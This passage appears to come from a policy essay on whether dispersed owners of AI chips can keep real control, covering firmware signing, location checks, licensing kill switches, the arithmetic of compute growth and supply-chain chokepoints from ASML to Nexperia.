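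Signing protects owners from attackers who might install altered firmware, but it also prevents owners from running their own. Nvidia has required signed firmware for important functions of its GPUs since 2014. For years afterwards, Nouveau, an open-source driver written largely by volunteers, could not run many newer Nvidia cards at full speed because Nvidia had not released the signed firmware the driver needed to raise their clock speed.

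Nvidia could use the signing key to produce more restrictive firmware, but an owner who is content with the present version can decline to install it. Nvidia could get around this by bundling the restriction with something owners want, such as a security fix, or by putting it into new chips before selling them.

In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, Nvidia began limiting mining on new cards. The RTX 3060, released that February, detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed, while games ran normally. In May Nvidia added the limit to newly made cards of other models, but not to cards it had already sold.

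Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from the 3060. Miners recovered part of the lost speed over the following months and nearly all of it by mid-2022. Hackers who broke into Nvidia's systems that year demanded that the company drop the limit, and they leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malware look like Nvidia software. However, Nvidia was only trying to make the cards less attractive to miners, and a government might spend far more on making a restriction hard to remove.

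Some licences rely on legal enforcement. Since late 2017, the licence for Nvidia's gaming-card drivers has forbidden most use in data centres. A cooperative that built a data centre with gaming cards might be in breach, but the cards would keep working, and Nvidia would have to go to court to stop the cooperative from using them.

Nvidia enforces other licences in software. Its virtual GPU program, which divides one GPU among several virtual computers, slows down in stages if it has not obtained a licence within about 20 minutes of starting. Customers can run the licence server on their own network, but Nvidia must still issue the licences. Owners who use a whole GPU directly don't need this program. Intel went further and sold server processors with some circuits locked until the customer paid to activate them.

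### Updates and repairs

A manufacturer can also make a chip less useful by ending software support for it. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA without support for the V100, an accelerator from 2017. V100s still work with older versions, but new programs increasingly need a later version. Withholding updates from a single owner would be harder, because Nvidia publishes most drivers for download and the owner could get a copy from somebody else. To prevent that, Nvidia would have to tie each copy to a particular chip.

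Nobody can copy a replacement part so easily. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, which is a rate of about 9% a year. If a fraction f of a fleet fails each year and the owner can neither repair nor replace the failures, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)ᵗ.

If chips failed at a rate of 9% a year, 75% of them would still work after three years and 62% after five. The real loss would probably be smaller, because restarting a machine clears some faults.

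Independent repairers can slow it further. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes shops in China that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that one firm in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Shenzhen has an unusual number of skilled repairers and a large supply of dead boards, both of which would be harder for a cooperative in Montana to find.

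### Checking where a chip is

Location verification does not slow a chip, but it tells officials which owners to investigate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the best approach combines "ping-based" checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. In a ping-based check, a server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

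d = 100t kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so an honest owner with a poor connection might have to prove where the chip is.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the chip's private key as the main weakness of these checks, because anyone who extracted it could send correct replies from a computer in another place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and officials would then know that it was missing but not where it had gone. CSET expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It considers the expense feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

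Nvidia already ships a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. In December 2025 Nvidia described its software for managing data-centre fleets as "opt-in". On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds, the smaller specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States. The tool covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Even if all of them were B200s, they would equal only about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

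Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Fleet Intelligence tool is free. Nvidia's announcement makes it compulsory for smaller cloud companies but does not mention the hyperscalers. Nvidia also said it would apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide. Martin reports that the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. They can limit whom a data centre there may serve, even after its owner has bought the chips.

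Congress may soon require some kind of check. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to set standards for security mechanisms on advanced chips. An amendment drafted that August for the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required chips to have location verification before export. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals could satisfy it.

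*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March text, which gives the department a year to impose the requirement on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore reach some second-hand sales abroad, but not chips that stay with owners in the United States. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

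The committee advanced the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his account. The bill's supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet voted on in early December 2026.

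### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Buterin's emergency brake, with its weekly signatures, is a form of offline licensing. A regulator signs a licence for a specific chip that limits how long it may run or how much computing it may do. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and counts down the remaining allowance. When the licence runs out, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads another.

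Suppose that each licence lasts L days and that owners renew on different days. If the regulator stops issuing licences, the share of chips still working t days later is

1 − t / L.

If weekly licences were no longer renewed, half the chips would stop working within three and a half days and the rest by the end of the week. Yearly licences would give owners several months to challenge the decision or find other chips.

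No company sells AI accelerators with such a system, but it might not require new hardware. James Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year, if those chips could verify firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggested that the H100 could do all three. Someone with physical access to a chip might still defeat the check, though doing this reliably to thousands of chips could be expensive.

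Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design that places a separate secure processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors or control which other chips the accelerator communicates with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

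Another of their proposals would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not easily join other groups to train a model. In ordinary training, the machines repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days to send at 10 megabytes a second. Researchers keep finding ways to exchange less data, but a strict enough limit would largely prevent small owners from pooling their chips for training.

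### The kill-switch dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that hackers could exploit any such feature. Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers and Beijing wanted those customers to buy Chinese chips.

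Nvidia holds the keys that sign its firmware, so even if its denial is entirely true, it could add a restriction later, or a government could order it to. Owners therefore have to trust both the chip as sold and any firmware Nvidia signs afterwards.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar argument against the Chip Security Act, warning that location checks could create weaknesses in systems that depend on the chips. Better engineering might prevent those weaknesses. But people who want dispersed ownership would still worry, because a switch that no hacker could defeat would give whoever controlled it more dependable power over the chips.

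Supporters of location checks answer that without them, fewer chips may be sold. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, argues that officials now have to choose between broad restrictions and approving exports that smugglers divert. It says location checks could let officials approve more exports without government surveillance of users. That could benefit small owners abroad. Jensen Huang, whose company built a tool for checking location, is more cautious about what it can do. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

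Other supporters have in mind a future agreement to restrain dangerous AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a system in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. Barnett warns that if AI chips spread widely, governments might never be able to reverse the spread. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute makes chips easier to locate because fewer governments have to cooperate. Concentrating compute conflicts directly with the hope that wide ownership will protect people from a monopoly.

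Both sides could accept an exemption for small owners, but it might not last. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium cluster that could take part in a large, secret training run. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lowest rate, 185 chips could do the work of 5,000 after three years. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability from unmonitored owners would have to keep lowering the exemption limit until the rules covered cooperatives and perhaps households.

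### Keys, connections and the date of sale

A manufacturer that holds the only key can stop every chip on its own, and its government may be able to force it to. If the key is instead divided among n bodies that can sign licences, and a chip needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. Buterin's proposal requires all three of three signatures, so each body has a veto. If two of three were required, two bodies would have to refuse, and if only one were required, all three would. Requiring only one signature protects owners best but makes an emergency shutdown less reliable, because a single dissenting body could keep the chips running.

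CSET recommends that a third party run the location-check servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would certify that party. This would reduce the manufacturer's influence more than the government's. Buterin's rule that every signature must work for all devices protects a small owner better, because a ruler who wanted to stop that owner's chips would have to stop friendly owners' chips too.

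Keeping a chip offline protects its owner from some controls but not others. A household that runs a downloaded model on a disconnected gaming card avoids unwanted updates and online location checks. A network such as Gonka can't disconnect its chips because it answers requests from outside users. Offline licensing can still restrict a disconnected chip because, despite the name, the owner has to get the next licence from someone.

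Controls are easiest to impose before chips are sold. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and an owner has little reason to install firmware that adds a kill switch. A government could make the update compulsory, but it would detect noncompliance more easily in a large data centre than in a garage.

Rapid growth in compute would make those refusals matter less. If every new chip contained a control and the world's compute doubled each year, the older chips would provide half of that compute after one year and an eighth after three, even if none of them broke. A controller that could wait would not need to recall or disable them.

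## Building faster than everyone else

A company or government can weaken dispersed owners of AI compute without touching their machines by adding chips faster than they do. How fast the owners' share shrinks depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows and how many of the new chips the owners get.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Let d be the share of the world's compute that dispersed owners hold at the start, a the share of new chips they receive, and g the factor by which the total stock grows each year. If the stock triples every year, for example, g is 3. Call the starting stock 1. After t years the total is gᵗ, of which gᵗ − 1 is new. The owners still have their original d, plus a fraction a of everything added since, so they hold

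d + a(gᵗ − 1).

Dividing by the total, gᵗ, gives their share after t years:

share = a + (d − a) / gᵗ.

As gᵗ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the owners' share of the stock approaches a, their share of new supply, whatever d was. The formula ignores retirements, which probably have only a small effect on the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. But owners who got no new chips would lose share faster than the formula implies as their old ones failed.

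The table follows dispersed owners who start with half of the world's compute, far more than they hold today.

| Share of new chips (a) | Yearly growth of the stock (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3 | 23.3% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| 0% | 1.3 | 38.5% | 29.6% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 40.8% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| 50% | Any | 50% | 50% | 50% |

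If an owner gets no new chips, its share of the total stock halves every ln 2 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the stock grows each year. That is about 2.6 years if the stock grows by 30% a year, but less than eight months if it triples. Getting even a tenth of the new chips makes a large difference in the long run, because the owner's share then never falls below 10%.

If production stops for everyone, g is 1 and each owner's share stays the same. An earthquake that closed TSMC's fabs would stop both small owners and Google from buying chips. A controller who wants to dilute other owners' shares therefore has to keep the factories running and keep those owners from getting the chips.

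Fast growth can also help newcomers. Suppose that cooperatives own no chips today but get 30% of the new ones. If the total stock triples each year, they hold 20% of it after one year and nearly 27% after two. If it grows by only 30% a year, they hold 7% and then 12%. So rapid growth would help spread ownership if small buyers could get a large share of the new supply.

So far they get very little of it. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) compares this with the roughly $690 billion that the hyperscalers planned to invest that year. That is about $23,000 of planned private investment for every dollar Congress approved for the resource.

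The formula also gives the share of new supply that a group must have received. According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, the world's stock of AI compute grew about eightfold between March 2024 and December 2025, so the five hyperscalers must have acquired about 72% of the new compute to raise their share as they did. If they keep getting 72%, their share of the stock will level off at about that figure. To push everyone else's share much lower, they would have to take more than 72% of each year's output.

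### How fast the stock is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year, an increase of roughly 13 million. Data centres need time to install chips, so not all of the 20 million were running yet. Epoch AI allows three to six months for installation and estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running.

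Growth has been slightly slower since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year throughout 2026, that year would add 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 53 million and making g about 2.7. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later estimated, in November 2026, that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

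Over longer periods, the growth rate depends on which chips are counted. The total computing power of all the major designers' chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI gives a rate of 2.3-fold a year for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019. Even at the lower rate, an owner that stopped buying chips would lose half its share of the total in ten months.

One quarter's output of chips can now rival a fleet that took years to build. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold in the world by the end of 2025. That was double the computing power it shipped the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

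A single company can't outgrow the world indefinitely, however. Epoch AI gives the example of two AI developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and have roughly 80% within five. But a group with share s that quadruples its compute needs 3s of additional chips, from a yearly addition equal to twice the existing stock, so it must get

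1.5s

of all new chips. With 20% of the stock, the two developers need 30% of the new chips. Once they have two-thirds, they need every new chip in the world, and after that they can grow no faster than the factories do. OpenAI has grown at that pace, but mostly on rented machines, so part of this concentration would be in use and not in ownership.

### Planned capacity

TSMC's plans for CoWoS packaging give some idea of how long rapid growth can last. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on equipment makers' accounts, gives figures up to 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the 2028 figure.

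| Period | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Just over 30,000 | – |
| 2025 | 70,000 | About 2-fold |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

Capacity keeps rising, but by a smaller factor each year. These targets could be too low. Suppliers first expected 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and some now think TSMC could reach 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. Other packaging companies that partner with TSMC are adding capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

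Chip packages are also getting larger. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC's largest package in mass production is 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For 2028, TSMC plans a package 14 times that exposure area, with room for 20 stacks of HBM. Fewer packages of that size fit on a wafer, but each has far more computing power, so wafer counts alone do not determine how much compute the factories will produce.

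Even on the pessimistic assumptions that a wafer in 2028 carries no more computing power than one in 2026 and that chip output grows only as fast as CoWoS capacity in the table, the world's stock of AI compute would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Growth in the stock slows later than growth in output, because even constant output keeps adding chips. If factories did not expand and the world added 33 million H100-equivalents every year from 2026 onwards, the stock would grow 1.6-fold in 2027, 1.4-fold in 2028 and 1.3-fold in 2029. An owner with half the stock at the end of 2026 who bought nothing more would then have about 17% at the end of 2029.

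Packaging is only one step, and output grows only as fast as the slowest step. TSMC expects capacity for its two most advanced processes, 2nm and A16, to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. Memory makers have not given comparable figures in their recent statements, but the outlook for memory is worse. Samsung and SK Hynix are investing more in factories but still expect shortages to last for years, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026). CNAS notes that memory makers have hardly improved the density of their chips in a decade, so they have to build more factories to produce much more memory.

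### Cleanrooms, electricity and money

Packaging lines can expand sooner than fabs, which need large, almost dust-free cleanrooms. The wait for packaging equipment is seven to nine months or more, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TSMC has already raised output on its 3nm lines by postponing maintenance, which it can do only temporarily.

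Customers have also reserved much of the new capacity. CNAS reports that they have booked TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028 and all the output of a fourth Arizona fab that was not yet under construction. The long-term memory contracts likewise reserve future supply. Because suppliers are building the new capacity for buyers who reserved it, small owners can expect g to stay high and a to stay low for the next few years.

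Electricity limited AI companies more often than chips did in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, and it could do so again. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year and more than triples in two years. A company that cannot get the power has little reason to order the chips, and chipmakers who see fewer orders build less. Electricity is less of a constraint for a household with one accelerator than for a company that wants a gigawatt in one place, because one accelerator draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

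Money may be the hardest limit to get around. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for the compute they add each year to keep growing 2.5-fold annually, buyers would have to multiply their spending by 1.9 every year. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or nearly 7% of the world's present output. The hyperscalers already use most of their operating profits for this investment, which has been growing by about 70% a year. If spending kept growing at that rate and chips kept improving, the compute added each year would grow about 2.2-fold annually.

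Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers can't keep quadrupling their compute for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But if it did, the companies that owned the most compute would probably get much of the extra income and could spend it on more chips.

A slowdown would let dispersed owners keep their share for longer but make it harder for new ones to catch up. Shortages also help people who already own chips and hurt those who want to buy them. CNAS reports that an H100 rented for more in 2026 than several years earlier, so someone who had bought one in 2023 could charge more for its use, even though they held a much smaller share of the world's compute.

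### A maker that could have kept its machines

In most of these examples the chipmaker sells to a buyer who then outbuilds the small owners. A chipmaker with a large lead could instead keep the best machines for itself. The Chinese company Bitmain had such a lead in Bitcoin mining. Miners use specialised chips to compete for the right to add transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and they receive newly issued coins roughly in proportion to their share of the network's computing power. A miner who buys no new machines therefore earns fewer coins as other miners add more.

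Bitmain had 74.5% of the market for mining hardware by revenue in 2017, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. It also ran 11 mining farms in China. If it had kept all its new machines, its customers would have had to buy from a few much smaller manufacturers, and the customers' share of the coins would have shrunk.

Bitmain instead shifted from mining toward selling hardware. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO* reports that Bitmain's own mining fell from 18.4% of its revenue in 2016 to 3.3% in the first quarter of 2018. Hardware sales rose from 79% of revenue in 2015 to 94% in the first half of 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). Selling hardware was very profitable, and the company's net profit rose from $48.6 million in 2015 to $701.4 million in 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears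 Up for IPO* (2018).

Those percentages do not show that Bitmain was mining less, because its revenue was growing so fast that income from its own mining could have risen while falling as a share of the total. Revenue figures also understate how much of its output Bitmain used itself, because a machine it kept brought in no sales revenue, only coins over the following months.

Bitmain had more influence over other people's machines than its mining income suggests. Its two mining pools accounted for 37.1% of the network's computing power, according to Euromoney. A pool combines many miners' machines and divides the rewards among them, so Bitmain did not own all of that power, as Fortune (2018) points out. But it coordinated machines that belonged to others, much as a network such as Gonka would.

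One likely reason for selling is that a buyer paid for a machine immediately, while the income from keeping it depended on the future price of bitcoin. An AI chipmaker might likewise sell its chips for as long as buyers pay more than it could earn by using them. Google has instead kept most of its TPUs, though it has begun selling some to Anthropic. A chipmaker might also value its chips at more than any cooperative could pay if it expected AI to bring it political power or a decisive lead over its rivals.

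### When a small share is enough

Bitcoin miners earn coins according to their share of the total computing power, so if every miner doubled its machines, none would earn more. Many uses of AI are different, because a chip used to answer a doctor's questions is just as useful after Google buys another million chips.

A small share of today's stock is also a lot of computing power. One percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, about twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It is also as much as the world's largest AI data centre had in February 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. If only 12 million were in operation, 1% would still be 120,000, more than OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2023.

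Two hundred thousand H100s would be enough to train a very large model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At a third of their rated 8-bit speed, the chips would perform that many in about 44 days, but they would have to work together in a few well-connected data centres. Households that owned one each would struggle to exchange data fast enough, so in their case the comparison holds better for running models than for training.

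Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the owner needs at least 13 of them. A household with a single accelerator has to use a smaller model or join a cooperative, whatever its share of the world's compute.

Better algorithms keep lowering such requirements. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of the decline comes from cheaper new hardware, which does not help someone with old chips. But the performance per dollar of new chips improves by only about 30% a year, so most of even a 9-fold fall must have other causes. If those causes are mainly better models and software, a fleet of chips that serves 100 people this year could serve about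 700 next year at the same quality.

Owners of old chips can benefit from better models only if they have access to them. The most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If developers stopped publishing weights, or kept their best methods secret, these owners would benefit much less.

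Old chips eventually go out of date for demanding work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Rated speed may also understate how far old chips fall behind. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, much faster than its rated compute. If new chips explain the difference, an owner who began the year with half of both and bought no chips would end it with 19% of the rated compute but only 11% of the capacity to run agents.

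Better algorithms don't change an owner's relative position when everyone can use them. A method that makes each chip three times as productive triples the output of both a cooperative and Google, so the ratio between them stays the same. Whether a falling share matters therefore depends on the owner's goals.

Some owners of AI compute need only enough memory and speed for their users, no matter how many chips anyone else has. They include a person who wants a private assistant, a clinic that wants to analyse records without sending them to a cloud company, a newspaper that wants a model no government can withdraw, and a network that keeps a published model available after a ban.

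Relative position matters when the owner faces an opponent, as do groups racing to build the most capable model, armies, and traders who profit by reacting first. It matters partly in defence against hackers. A cooperative has to search only its own systems for weaknesses, a much smaller task than searching the whole internet, but it has to find them before attackers with better models do. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, which gives attackers using closed models a long head start.

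Checking a ruler's power, the main political purpose of wide ownership, depends on relative position too. A hundred thousand owners can refuse to let a ruler use their chips, but the refusal costs the ruler only their share of the total. Suppose that they hold a share s, and that the ruler controls everything else and gets every new chip. The ruler will have as much compute as the whole world had on the day of the refusal after

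t = ln(1 + s) / ln g years.

If the stock triples each year and the owners hold half of it, building as much new compute as they hold takes about four and a half months. If they refuse two years later, after their share has fallen to 5.6%, it takes 18 days.

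## What limits the power of chip suppliers and governments

A ruler who wants to build more compute than anyone else needs a steady supply of new accelerators, and no country can make them alone. Companies and governments at different chokepoints can therefore limit one another's power. How much this helps dispersed owners of compute depends on whether a company or government can only stop production, which keeps new chips from everyone, or can also choose who gets them.

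### Stopping production and directing it

Suppose that in one month the factories have enough computing dies for L accelerators, enough HBM for M and enough packaging capacity for K. The number they can finish is the smallest of the three:

output = min(L, M, K).

A single essential supplier may be able to stop chip production by withholding its part, but it can't raise output by making more of that part unless the other suppliers have spare capacity. Expanding production therefore requires every essential supplier to cooperate. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so its refusal would be enough to stop production. HBM has three makers, so a company refused by one could still turn to the other two. But two of the three are in South Korea, so the South Korean government could withhold about four-fifths of the supply.

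The table applies this to six governments. The delays follow from the lead times that Epoch AI assumes for each component.

| Government | What it could withhold | What it would still need from abroad | When accelerator sales would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's and other designers' chips, design software, etching and deposition machines | Taiwanese dies and packaging, South Korean HBM, Dutch EUV machines | At once |
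| Taiwan | Most leading-edge dies and nearly all CoWoS packaging | Designs, machines, HBM and most of its fuel | After about two months |
| South Korea | About four-fifths of HBM | American designs, Taiwanese dies and packaging, Dutch EUV machines | After about two months |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, parts and servicing | Nearly everything else, including German mirrors and American light sources | About three months after the machines stopped |
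| Japan | Photoresist, wafers and the machines that coat them | Designs, EUV machines, Taiwanese dies and packaging | About three months after fabs used up their stocks |
| China | Gallium, rare earths and other minerals | EUV machines and most leading-edge chips | After manufacturers used up their stocks |

The United States comes closest to directing production, because the main chip designers and the largest buyers are American. But its memory company, Micron, makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan's government could order TSMC to serve only chosen customers, but TSMC would need designs and memory from abroad to supply them with anything useful.

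Suppliers early in the chain also have trouble targeting a particular owner of AI chips. ASML sells machines to fabs and has no say over who will own the accelerators made with them, so stopping TSMC's machines would hurt Google far more than it would hurt a cooperative.

A government that controls an input a chip manufacturer needs for all its customers can still target one of them by threatening to withhold the input unless the manufacturer drops that customer. The United States did this in 2020, when TSMC stopped serving Huawei to keep its access to American machines. Carrying out the threat would have cut off Nvidia and Apple too, but TSMC had other buyers for Huawei's capacity and little reason to test whether the United States would do it.

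### Service engineers, licences and minerals

ASML keeps some power over its machines after delivery because it services them. Fortune (2024) reported that the US government has pressed the Dutch to stop this servicing in China. Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported in May 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely switch off EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report relied on anonymous sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

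If ASML can switch off its EUV machines in Taiwan, it can probably do the same in Arizona, so an American ruler would have reason to stay on good terms with the Dutch. But TSMC is ASML's largest customer for these machines, and switching them off would wreck ASML's business. Withdrawing engineers would be slower and easier to reverse.

The US government has similar power over South Korean memory plants in China, which use American equipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department replaced their standing permission to import it with annual licences that limit the quantity. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, SK Hynix then wanted more equipment for its plant in Dalian, which makes NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two factories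 in New York and argued that extra production in Dalian would help pay for them.

Solidigm's executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times by early November 2026, and the department had neither approved nor formally denied the licence. Although Washington could withhold the equipment, SK Hynix could refuse to build factories that Washington wanted. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that American policy risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, although they can no longer count on getting Western equipment.

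China has used minerals to constrain the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China introduced controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October. The October rules covered some goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. After Presidents Xi and Trump met, China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them.

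China also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States. In November 2026 it extended that suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short extensions let Beijing restore the wider ban quickly if talks fail, but they also give American buyers time to stockpile gallium, which would weaken the next ban.

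### The Nexperia dispute

In autumn 2025 the Dutch and Chinese governments each tried to control Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics and is owned by China's Wingtech. The Dutch economics minister feared that Europe would lose crucial know-how and used a rarely invoked law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed the company's shares under management.

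China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports. The factory cut, packaged and tested wafers that Nexperia made in Germany and Britain, and about 70% of the company's shipments had passed through it. Carmakers ran low on chips, and Honda had to close a plant in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). The minister suspended the order on 19 November, less than six weeks after announcing it.

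Nexperia stayed divided. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported in September 2026 that the Chinese half could not get wafers from the European factories and the Dutch half could not use the Chinese packaging plants. The Chinese half found local wafer suppliers, began trial production in July and August, and expected to have a fully domestic supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of the year. Most of this information comes from the Chinese half's management.

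In November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others over an alleged rival chip supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Each government could disrupt the other's half of the company but could not make it work. Replacing the missing wafers took most of a year, even for simple chips.

### Seizing a fab

A government that seized a leading-edge fab would face the same problem with far more complicated products. It would have the building and machines, but to make anything new it would need ASML's parts and engineers, Japanese photoresist, American software and the designers' cooperation. It would also need the fab's own staff, who know how to keep the yield up. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, EUV machines would stop without their many technicians, and those specialists probably wouldn't stay in Taiwan during an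 invasion.

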